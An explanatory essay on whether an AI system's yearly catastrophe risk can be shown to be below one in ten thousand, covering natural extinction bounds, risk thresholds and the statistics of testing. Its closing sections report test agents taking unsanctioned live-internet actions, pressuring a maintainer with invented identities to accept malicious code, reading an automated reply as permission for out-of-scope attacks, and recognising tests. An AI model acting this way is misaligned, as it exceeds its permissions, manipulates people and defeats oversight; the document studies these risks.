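# Can anyone show that an AI system's yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in ten thousand?

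## Where does the limit of one in ten thousand per year come from?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause human extinction. Someone might use it to make a weapon, such as an engineered virus, or the system might escape human control. Estimates of the danger differ enormously. AI researchers routinely give odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more, and when the wider public noticed this in September 2026, it set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. Those figures are guesses at how large the risk is. How much risk to accept is a separate question, which several dangerous industries have answered by setting a numerical limit.

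*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects some of these numbers as examples of risk thresholds, which are limits on acceptable estimated risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

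One proposed limit for AI is that a system should add no more to the yearly probability of human extinction than asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes already contribute. Humanity's long survival implies that this natural extinction rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year. Rounding that bound gives a limit of one in ten thousand per year.

Even if a government adopted this threshold and an AI system were safe enough to meet it, there might be no way to show that it does. Showing this means giving evidence that would justify an informed, independent assessor in believing that the system meets the threshold. In established safety-critical industries, developers often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

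It also matters whether a probability expresses chance in the world or lack of knowledge. A fair die lands on six a sixth of the time, however carefully anyone studies it. But someone who gives even odds that a sealed envelope holds a cheque is describing her own ignorance, since the cheque is either there or not. The risk from an AI system involves both kinds of uncertainty. The system's internal structure may already determine whether it would seize power given the opportunity, in which case a probability that it would do so reflects its developers' lack of knowledge. Whether the opportunity arises this year depends partly on chance.

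Confidence is the probability that a claim is true, and the claim can itself be about a probability. Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence that a system's yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. The 95% describes her evidence for that claim about the system, so further study can raise her confidence without changing the system's risk.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

The figure of 1 in 14,000 comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, by three Oxford researchers, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019). They asked how high the total rate of extinction from natural causes could be, given that humanity is still here. They took this approach because there are no past human extinctions to count, and adding up the known hazards would have missed any undiscovered ones.

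Suppose the probability of extinction is the same small number, m, every year. Fossil studies of many groups of species suggest that a constant rate is a fair approximation. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, and the chance of surviving t years is (1 − m)^t, which is very nearly exp(−mt). The oldest anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so t is roughly 200,000.

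Each value of m implies a probability that humanity would have survived this long. At a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, which the three researchers use as their baseline, survival for 200,000 years was almost certain. At higher rates, it was less likely. To find the rate at which survival had a one-in-a-million chance, we set exp(−mt) equal to one millionth. Then mt is the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, and dividing by 200,000 gives m = 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 per year. If we instead reject any rate that gives survival less than a one-in-ten chance, mt is 2.3 and the upper bound on m falls to 1 in 87,000.

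A longer record gives a tighter bound, and there is some choice about where the human record begins. The bounds for the four starting points that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider are these:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Bound if survival took one-in-ten luck | Bound if survival took one-in-a-million luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
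| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

It is easy to misread the one in a million as the probability that nature's true rate exceeds 1 in 14,000. It measures how lucky humanity would have been if the rate were that high. Turning it into a probability about the rate requires some opinion held beforehand about which rates are plausible. (Someone who began by treating all rates as equally plausible would end up with the same one in a million.)

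The formula assumes a constant rate, but it also bounds the average of a rate that went up and down. A more serious restriction is that the bound covers only hazards that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Two hundred thousand years of survival are no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century, or from AI.

### Could the record be misleading?

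This calculation is subject to survivorship bias, because only a species that has survived can date its own fossils. Such a species will find a record of survival even if its world was very dangerous and it was lucky. If the ability to do science takes a long time to develop, any species able to do the calculation will find a long record, so the length of the record might carry no information about the danger.

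To measure this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that after *Homo sapiens* appears, it must pass some further step, such as language, writing or science, before anyone can examine the record. They then recompute the likelihoods using only the worlds in which that step came before extinction. In their simplest model, the step has the same chance of happening each year. The bias disappears if the step tends to come quickly, and is largest if it tends to take vastly longer than 200,000 years. Even then the bias is mild, loosening the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

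The bias stays small because, in a very dangerous world, the species that reach science are the ones that got there quickly. Suppose the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 per year and a step needed to reach science takes a million years on average. Nearly every such species dies out first, and the few that reach science do so after about 1,000 years. A survival record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against a rate that high.

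This reply assumes that science could have arrived earlier. In the paper's last model, science cannot arrive before a fixed time τ. The likelihood becomes exp(−m(t − τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ were 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of the record would count, and the bound at a likelihood of one in a million would rise to about 1 in 360 per year. If τ were the full 200,000 years, the record would provide no evidence at all. Models in which observers arise only after many successive steps approach the same result if there are enough steps.

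The three researchers reject the fixed-time model as implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, they put humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million (exp(−20) is closer to 1 in 485 million, which strengthens their case). Their main argument is that anyone who explains humanity's survival by such luck must also believe that science was even less likely to arrive early, and it is hard to see what could justify such certainty. They also cite archaeological evidence. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, so the timing evidently varied. Early art is only indirect evidence about when science could have arisen, however, and the researchers concede that the fixed-time model is hard to test directly.

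Other species offer a better check, since whether another mammal went extinct had little effect on whether humans would exist to observe it. The highest of the median estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year. Species in the human lineage typically lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. There were eighteen mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. All of these rates are well below 1 in 14,000. By one estimate, however, volcanic eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material recur every 17,000 years, nearly as often as that upper bound allows for human extinction. But human communities in southern Africa thrived through the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, so an eruption of this class is far from certain to cause extinction.

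### How strict is one in ten thousand?

The threshold is lenient if it is meant to match nature's risk. One in 14,000 is the highest natural rate that is at all compatible with the record, and the actual rate is probably much lower. Rounding 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 10,000 loosens the limit by a further factor of 1.4. If the natural rate is below 1 in 870,000, as the record of the genus *Homo* suggests, then the combined yearly risk from nature and a single AI system at the threshold would be more than 88 times the risk from nature alone.

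A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 also accumulates, to about 1% over a century and nearly 10% over a thousand years. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a civilisation that keeps accepting small chances of extinction will eventually go extinct. That follows only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough, but a fixed yearly limit does not require it to fall.

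The threshold also looks lenient compared with the rules for ordinary hazards. An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year exposes every person on Earth to at least that risk of death. The British nuclear industry calls any risk to a member of the public above that level unacceptable. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators apply a limit of 1 in a million to individuals, which is a hundred times stricter. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800,000 lives a year.

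Regulators also tend to be stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. Applied to eight billion deaths, far more than it was designed for, the Dutch formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year. That limit is too small to be usable, which suggests that rules for industrial accidents can't be extended to human extinction.

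The threshold looks less lax when compared with risks that humanity has already run. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most conservative bound. The one in a thousand is their assumption, and having run a risk once is a poor reason to accept it again.

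Basing the limit on natural risk has the advantage that the number can be estimated from fossils, so nobody has to put a value on the human future. But people tolerate the risk from asteroids because they have had no choice, and tolerating a hazard that no one created is hardly consent to one that a company creates. A limit based on natural risk also leaves out benefits. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators usually set limits by looking at the risks people willingly take or by copying other industries, and occasionally by weighing costs against benefits. They think AI may need this last method because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry.

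### What the number leaves undefined

A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 sounds exact until someone tries to apply it.

The bound from nature concerns extinction, and most disasters that people fear from AI would not cause it. *Extinction of the human species* cites a common definition of a global catastrophe as one that kills ten million people or does ten trillion dollars of damage, and adds that only some such catastrophes would end the species. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on disasters of that size would be much stricter, since many more events would count. It would also lose its justification, which is that humanity's survival puts a ceiling on how often nature causes extinction. Humanity survives disasters that kill ten million people, so its survival does not limit how often nature could cause them.

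The limit for each system also depends on how many systems there are. If ten AI systems each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the risks are independent, together they carry about 1 in 1,000 per year, or nearly 10% per century. To keep the combined risk at 1 in 10,000 per year, a regulator would have to limit each system to 1 in 100,000, or to 1 in a million if there were a hundred systems. Splitting each system's limit equally among three routes to extinction, such as engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control, would leave a third of it for each route. If the ten systems shared a hidden flaw that would make them all fail together, the combined risk could be much closer to the risk of one system, but a regulator would need to know about the flaw to use that lower figure.

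The US Federal Aviation Administration has dealt with a small version of this problem. It used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Koessler and colleagues observe that the overall allowance hardly changed. The agency could do this because it licenses the launches and had agreed what to count. For AI, no one has decided whether the allowance of 1 in 10,000 applies to a model, a company or the world.

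The limit could also apply either to the total risk or only to the risk that AI adds. The two are nearly the same for an AI system that escapes control, since that danger would not exist without AI. For a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, some risk exists even without AI, and Koessler and colleagues prefer to count only the increase. The size of that increase depends on the baseline. A developer could compare its new system with a world that has no AI, or with a world that already has its competitors' systems, which may make the increase look tiny. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers may also include the systems they expect from rivals in the baseline, each could behave recklessly and justify it partly by saying that the others will too.

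Finally, the choice of unit matters. Aviation counts risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year, and both units measure the activity that creates the danger. AI companies make their largest decisions when they release a system. Suppose the limit were 1 in 10,000 per release, and ten companies each released four systems a year. The total risk would be about 1 in 250 per year, or roughly one in three over a century. A yearly limit avoids this multiplication only if it applies to all the systems in use combined. Even then, a count confined to the first twelve months would miss harm that arrives later. For example, a group that gets help from an AI system this year might need several more years to build its weapon.

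### Other proposed limits

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has come closest to proposing nature's rate as a limit for AI. He gave pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him saying that the risk should be "comparable or better than the background risk that we face from asteroids", and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. The judge ruled in April 2026 that he could not discuss extinction at the trial, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

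Russell's figure is about 7,000 times stricter than the Oxford bound of 1 in 14,000, although both are meant to describe the natural background risk. Part of the gap arises because Russell considers only asteroids, while the Oxford bound covers every natural cause, known or unknown. The rest arises because the Oxford figure is an upper limit and Russell's is more like an estimate. His figure is close to the frequency of the five largest mass extinctions, about one per 108 million years. But a species can die out without a mass extinction, and the ordinary lifespans of mammal and early human species suggest a risk nearer 1 in a million per year. A limit of "no worse than nature" could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per year, depending on whose figure for natural risk is used.

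Russell has also argued from nuclear power. Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, published in December 2025, quotes him reasoning that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Extinction is far worse than a meltdown, so its limit should be lower, but the argument doesn't establish how much lower. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports a talk in Munich in January 2026 in which the meltdown figure was one in a million, but the limit for extinction was still one in 100 million. That limit therefore looks more like a considered judgement than the result of a calculation.

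His statements of how far AI exceeds the acceptable risk need similar care. In the interview he called current systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, and in Munich he made the factor ten million. He got the larger factor by dividing the 10% risk that some chief executives acknowledge by a limit of one in 100 million. But the 10% is usually a probability over the whole future, while the limit is a yearly rate. Spread over fifty years, 10% is about 0.2% per year, which reduces the factor to 200,000. A yearly risk of 0.2% would still be twenty times the looser limit of 1 in 10,000.

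In Munich, Stuart Russell also said that developers should have to demonstrate, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit. At a summit in India in February 2026, he asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

Some of his colleagues at Berkeley have declined to name a figure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers risks well beyond extinction, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic loss, and gives neither definitive likelihoods nor explicit red lines. Raman, Madkour and colleagues argue that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions or are so uncertain that they may suggest only a broad range, when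 a regulator needs a single limit. They advise setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with generous margins of safety and comparing each system with a suitable base case. Koessler and colleagues also leave the acceptable number open. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured AI ability that trigger safeguards or a halt.

One in ten thousand is therefore the easiest of the proposed limits to meet and the easiest to show that a system meets. Evidence too weak to establish it could not establish one in 100 million either. The estimate that humanity's natural extinction risk is below 1 in 14,000 per year is based on 200,000 years of survival, and no AI system will have a record that long before its developers want to release it.

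## How much failure-free testing would the limit require?

A developer without a long record could try to build one by running its system before release and checking that nothing goes wrong. Engineers call this failure-free testing, and they have known for decades how much of it a given claim needs. A limit of one in ten thousand per year is about 1.1 in 100 million per hour. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call software ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours, and conclude that no practical amount of testing can confirm such a rate.

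Testers can't wait to see whether extinction happens, so a test failure has to mean an act by the system that would have led to extinction outside the test, such as releasing what it treats as a real pathogen. The calculations below favour the developer by assuming that assessors always recognise such an act and that the tests resemble real use.

### Thirty thousand years

Suppose a system's true rate of catastrophe, r, equals the limit of 0.0001 per year. The chance that it runs for T years without a catastrophe is exp(−rT), the same formula that gave the bound on natural extinction. For 1,000 years that chance is 90%, so a clean record that long would be weak evidence that the rate was below the limit.

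For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting exp(−rT) to 0.05 makes rT about 3, so T is about 30,000 years. For 99% confidence, rT is about 4.6 and T is about 46,000 years. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates the same multipliers for industrial software.

As with humanity's survival record, turning this 5% into a probability about the true rate requires a belief about that rate before seeing the results. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) therefore uses Bayesian reasoning, which updates this prior belief with the results. It represents an assessor who knows nothing by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. Under that assumption, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure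 has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further time t.

So a system that has run for one year without failure has only an even chance of running another year without failure. To raise that chance to 99.99%, the failure-free period t₀ must be about 10,000 years. This is shorter than 30,000 years because the claim is weaker. After 10,000 failure-free years, the assessor's average estimate of the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, but she has only 63% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. At 30,000 years her confidence reaches 95%, and the two methods agree.

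### What the assessor believed beforehand

An assessor usually knows something about a system before the test, and that knowledge can make the required test much shorter. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which software must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the developer can test it for only 1,000. They find prior beliefs that would make 1,000 hours without failure sufficient. In one case, the assessor already gives the software a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and in another she gives it 49.9%. The test raises these figures to 50%, so she had nearly all of that confidence before the test began.

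The same thing happens with the threshold for AI. Suppose an assessor thinks that a system is probably perfectly safe, meaning that it would never cause a catastrophe, but has no idea how dangerous it is if she is wrong. To be cautious, she assumes whichever failure rate would leave the highest risk after a clean test. She wants the chance of catastrophe in the next year to be no more than 1 in 10,000. The failure-free testing she needs is roughly this:

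| Prior belief that the system is perfectly safe | Failure-free years needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 390 |
| 99% | 37 |
| 99.9% | 3 |
| 99.96% | 1 |

For a one-year test to be enough, she must begin 99.96% sure that the system is perfectly safe. A year without failures then lowers her worst-case risk from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The rest of her confidence comes from her prior belief.

Her method is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs she can justify and assumes the worst about the rest. This caution can greatly increase the number of trials needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example in which an assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible needs 4,602 successful trials to be 99% sure that the next 46 will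 succeed. An assessor who commits to only part of that belief needs between 39,000 and 47,000. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for ultra-high reliability, even these partial beliefs strongly influence the result.

Inspecting a program of a few dozen lines might justify near-certainty that it contains no dangerous fault. Nobody can inspect a large neural network in that way, so 99.96% confidence that it has no such fault would need some other support. More testing of the same kind can't provide that support in a reasonable time.

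### A million copies

A developer could run many copies at once instead of waiting 30,000 years. Butler and Finelli considered this approach for a system that must fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculated how long a test would take on average to produce one failure. The right-hand column below shows a similar calculation for the AI threshold, using the 30,000 years needed for 95% confidence.

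| Copies on test | Butler and Finelli's system, to first failure | AI system, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 30,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 3,000 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 300 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | not given | 11 days |

Butler and Finelli thought that fault-tolerant hardware would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies. An AI developer pays only for the computing power to run each additional copy of a model, so it could easily meet a requirement of eleven days of testing.

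But the developer will usually deploy many copies too. If it deploys a million, and any one of them could cause the catastrophe, the permitted risk per copy falls by a factor of a million, to 1 in 10 billion per year. Showing that the risk is this low takes 30 billion copy-years of failure-free testing, or 30,000 years with a million copies on test. In general, the test takes 30,000 × N/M years, where N is the number of copies deployed and M is the number on test.

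Parallel testing therefore gives 95% confidence only if the tested exposure is at least 30,000 times a year's deployed exposure. A developer that deployed only ten copies could do this with a million test copies in about 110 days. Commercial systems, however, are used far more in deployment than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. At one billion a day, the threshold allows one catastrophe in 3.7 million billion queries. A test would need about 11 million billion queries without a failure, which is 30,000 years of the system's own traffic.

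Releasing a system gradually doesn't avoid this requirement either. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer begins with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. This limits the early risk, but an assessor with no prior knowledge could allow each year's use to be only about one ten-thousandth of all the failure-free use so far. At that rate, total use would take about 6,900 years to double. Deployment could grow at a useful speed only if the assessor started with a strong prior belief in the system's safety.

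Copies also make poor independent trials, because they share the same flaws. If a particular item of news would make a model behave dangerously, a million copies tested before the news broke would all pass. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can significantly change how much confidence a test justifies. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if a cautious assessor suspects the outcomes depend on one another, a long enough run of successes can eventually lower her confidence, because it also supports the idea that the later trials merely repeated the earlier ones. Her confidence can't fall this way if she gives some probability to the system being perfect.

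### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Newer methods try to estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for one to occur naturally. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that usually produces a harmless answer might produce a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues measure that probability for each query in a sample. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to larger samples.

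The researchers used 900 queries to predict the results of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Overall, their forecasts worked for up to a thousandfold increase in queries. Reaching the threshold from a test of a thousand queries would require extrapolating more than a trillionfold. They also warn that a test set may be too small to capture the most extreme behaviour, and this error grows as the forecast extends further.

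*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event, in this case a far too long answer, in stages. If one prompt in ten produces an answer above some length, and one in ten of those prompts produces an answer above a greater length, then one prompt in a hundred exceeds the greater length. The method searches near the prompts that passed one stage to find more that will pass the next, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate the probability of a severe case. A related method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then reweights the results to fit the original.

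Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often a behaviour would occur in deployment, because they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution. Realistic prompts would remove that objection. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses them, but Eshra and colleagues point out that the method loses resolution when events become rare enough.

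Working in stages also requires a scale for how close each safe answer is to disaster. Length is one such scale, but it is much harder to think of one for extinction, especially if a system behaved perfectly well until it had a real opportunity to take control, because the search would then have no series of slightly worse answers to follow.

### When danger is rare

Some systems are an exception because they can cause harm only on rare occasions, which a tester can produce much faster than they occur in normal use. For example, a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system may sit idle for months between demands. The idle hours carry little risk, so the test can leave them out.

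Butler and Finelli calculated how the test time depends on how often the software receives inputs in use, assuming that each input takes a tenth of a second to test and the required reliability per mission stays the same. At ten inputs a second, the test takes 1.14 million years. At one a day it takes 1.32 years, and at one a month it takes 16 days. They call these figures optimistic because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and the tester must also check whether every answer was right.

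Suppose an AI system's only dangerous power is to approve or refuse orders for the most hazardous DNA sequences, and it receives ten malicious orders a year. If we cautiously count every wrong approval as an extinction, the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year becomes 1 in 100,000 per order. By the same rule as before, 95% confidence requires about 300,000 trials without a failure. If each trial lasted an hour, a thousand copies of the system would finish in under two weeks. Deploying more copies wouldn't increase the number of trials needed, as long as the total number of malicious orders stayed at ten a year.

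That claim is demanding by the nuclear industry's standards, but a developer could feasibly test it. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands.

The calculation works only if someone can identify the dangerous occasions and set an upper bound on their number. For a general-purpose assistant, almost any conversation might be one of them. An attacker who is refused can try again with different wording, so ten demands a year could become ten thousand. A system trying to escape human control might also create its own opportunities, so the number of demands would depend partly on the system being tested.

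Ladkin adds several conditions that trials must meet to count. The software must start each trial in the same defined state, which a model without memory could do but one that keeps notes between tasks could not. The testers must detect every failure. The test inputs must also have exactly the same distribution as those in use, so running one scenario 300,000 times would establish little about any other. Ladkin gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives one particular combination of inputs, and routinely fails at its normal job while in that mode. A record of past operation could match future use in every respect except that one combination and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often the software will fail.

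### Fixing faults after release

Aircraft software is far safer than its tests could show, which seems to contradict the argument. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that testing can establish a rate of no more than one catastrophic failure in 10,000 hours for each critical system. With 100 such systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight-hours a year, that bound would allow 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number is about 40, from all causes. But nobody could have shown this level of safety beforehand, and it became known only after people had flown on the aircraft.

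Bishop attributes this to engineers finding and fixing faults in service, usually before any has caused an accident. Suppose each failure gives engineers a probability p_fix of finding and removing the fault. On average, the fault will cause 1/p_fix failures before it is removed. If a proportion p_acc of failures lead to accidents, then N faults cause an average of at most N × p_acc/p_fix accidents over the life of the fleet. If the fleet stays grounded during repairs, this limit doesn't depend on how often the software fails.

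In his example, Bishop assumes one fault, a one-in-ten chance of fixing it after each failure, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a failure causes an accident. That gives, on average, ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. If repairs are delayed by three months and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime, the average rises to 0.021 accidents. Spread over five years of growing use, this comes to about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the aviation target of one. Bishop admits that early users may run a higher risk and that regulators don't currently accept the argument.

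The formula applies only if people survive the failures. If the first failure causes extinction, p_acc is one, and the formula gives ten extinctions from a single fault. That result is absurd because nobody would be left after the first to repair anything.

A more hopeful version would count lesser incidents as the failures. An AI system might attempt something dangerous many times, be stopped, and be corrected. Over five years, the threshold allows a total extinction probability of 0.0005, and Bishop's figures give twenty times that. His example expects ten failures, so no more than one failure in 20,000 could lead to extinction if the total is to stay within the limit. Confirming that proportion from experience would take about 60,000 survivable failures. Because the limit is yearly, it also applies in the first year, when most of the faults are still there.

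Repairs can introduce new faults, though Bishop assumes they don't. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no bound on how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that the only apparent way to rule out a bad fix is another long period of failure-free running. Repairs also tend to start with the faults that cause errors most often, so the rarer ones remain. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If an AI system had one such fault and its error caused extinction, the yearly risk would be 1 in 5,000, twice the limit.

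### How far can testing go?

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say their 1990s work showed how much failure-free operation a claim needs at a given level of confidence, so that readers could judge whether that much testing was feasible. Feasibility differs between a reactor protection system with a few lines of code and a national air traffic network, and it changes as technology improves. People often cite the work of that decade as proof of a fixed ceiling on what testing can establish, but Littlewood and Strigini reply that they never set such a number. Bishop mentions a common claim that the ceiling lies between one failure in 100,000 hours and one in 10,000, roughly 900 to 9,000 times the AI threshold.

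One such change favours AI developers. Computers are now fast and cheap enough to simulate very long periods of operation, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle than it was. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the doubt then shifts to the equipment that runs the trials and the method for judging whether each response was correct. A developer that ran 300,000 simulated emergencies would still have to show that its AI system behaves in them as it would in a real one.

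## Do tests of AI systems resemble real use closely enough to count?

The calculations of test time assume that trials resemble real use, that testers recognise every failure, and that the system stays the same after the test. They also work only for failures that can safely happen during a test. Because testers cannot stage an extinction, they look for precursors, lesser events that could be steps towards a catastrophe, such as an unauthorised attack on someone else's computer. In 2026 testers published several rates for such precursors.

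### Ten runs in 122

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each run gave an AI agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, a security challenge to solve in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

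Ten in 122 runs is 8.2%. If the runs were independent trials of a single system, the exact 95% confidence interval would be 4.0% to 14.6%. (It contains every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of ten or more such runs and at least a 2.5% chance of ten or fewer.) But the runs involved several systems. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten in 43 runs, a rate of 21% with an interval from 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one in 35 runs, and the other five models for none in 44. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Linked runs provide less information than independent ones, so the real uncertainty is wider than these intervals.

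The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within its scope, though agents also misbehaved when the prompt was correct. OpenAI adds that the instructions didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

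In September, AISI reported on a simulation in which agents could attempt the same kind of attack without reaching any live system. The filters were off again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. Astra, which AISI tested before its public release, completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

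OpenAI's own alignment evaluations ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra less prone overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, nearly 500 times lower than 29.2%. Both results could be right, because the tests set different tasks and counted different acts. To estimate a rate for real use, an assessor would first have to know which of the tests real use resembles.

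### From precursor to catastrophe

An assessor needs two more numbers to turn a precursor rate into a yearly risk of catastrophe. Let p be the precursor rate, which is the chance of a precursor in each task, n the number of comparable tasks the system does in a year, and c the chance that a precursor leads to catastrophe. When the yearly risk is small, it is about n × p × c. The tests estimate p under test conditions, but they don't estimate n or c.

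Suppose p were 8.2% in real use too. With a hundred such tasks a year, staying within the threshold would require that no more than one precursor in 82,000 lead to extinction. With a million tasks a year, the limit would be one in 820 million. The July test gives almost no information about c, the chance that a precursor leads to extinction. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the ten runs and knows of no harm from any of them. Even if the actions were independent, that would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 15% of such actions do harm, and the harm meant here is far less severe than extinction.

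The value of c may also differ greatly between precursors, and a catastrophe could begin in a way that no tester has yet seen. AISI found information from past incidents useful for assessing models. It also said that a full assessment requires spotting failures that earlier models never showed, and described how to do this as an open technical question.

### Can a system tell that it is being tested?

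AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September result, meaning that Astra may have noticed signs that its environment was artificial and behaved differently. Researchers call the general ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness, and testers find it hard to prevent. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, AISI had taken countermeasures, but an agent inside a sealed test environment still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

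The resulting error could go in either direction. A model with hidden dangerous tendencies might behave better when it recognises a test, while one that takes the scenario for fiction might behave worse. AISI is unsure how far the agents in the July runs believed they were in a fictional scenario, so it isn't clear whether they would have been more or less careful in ordinary use.

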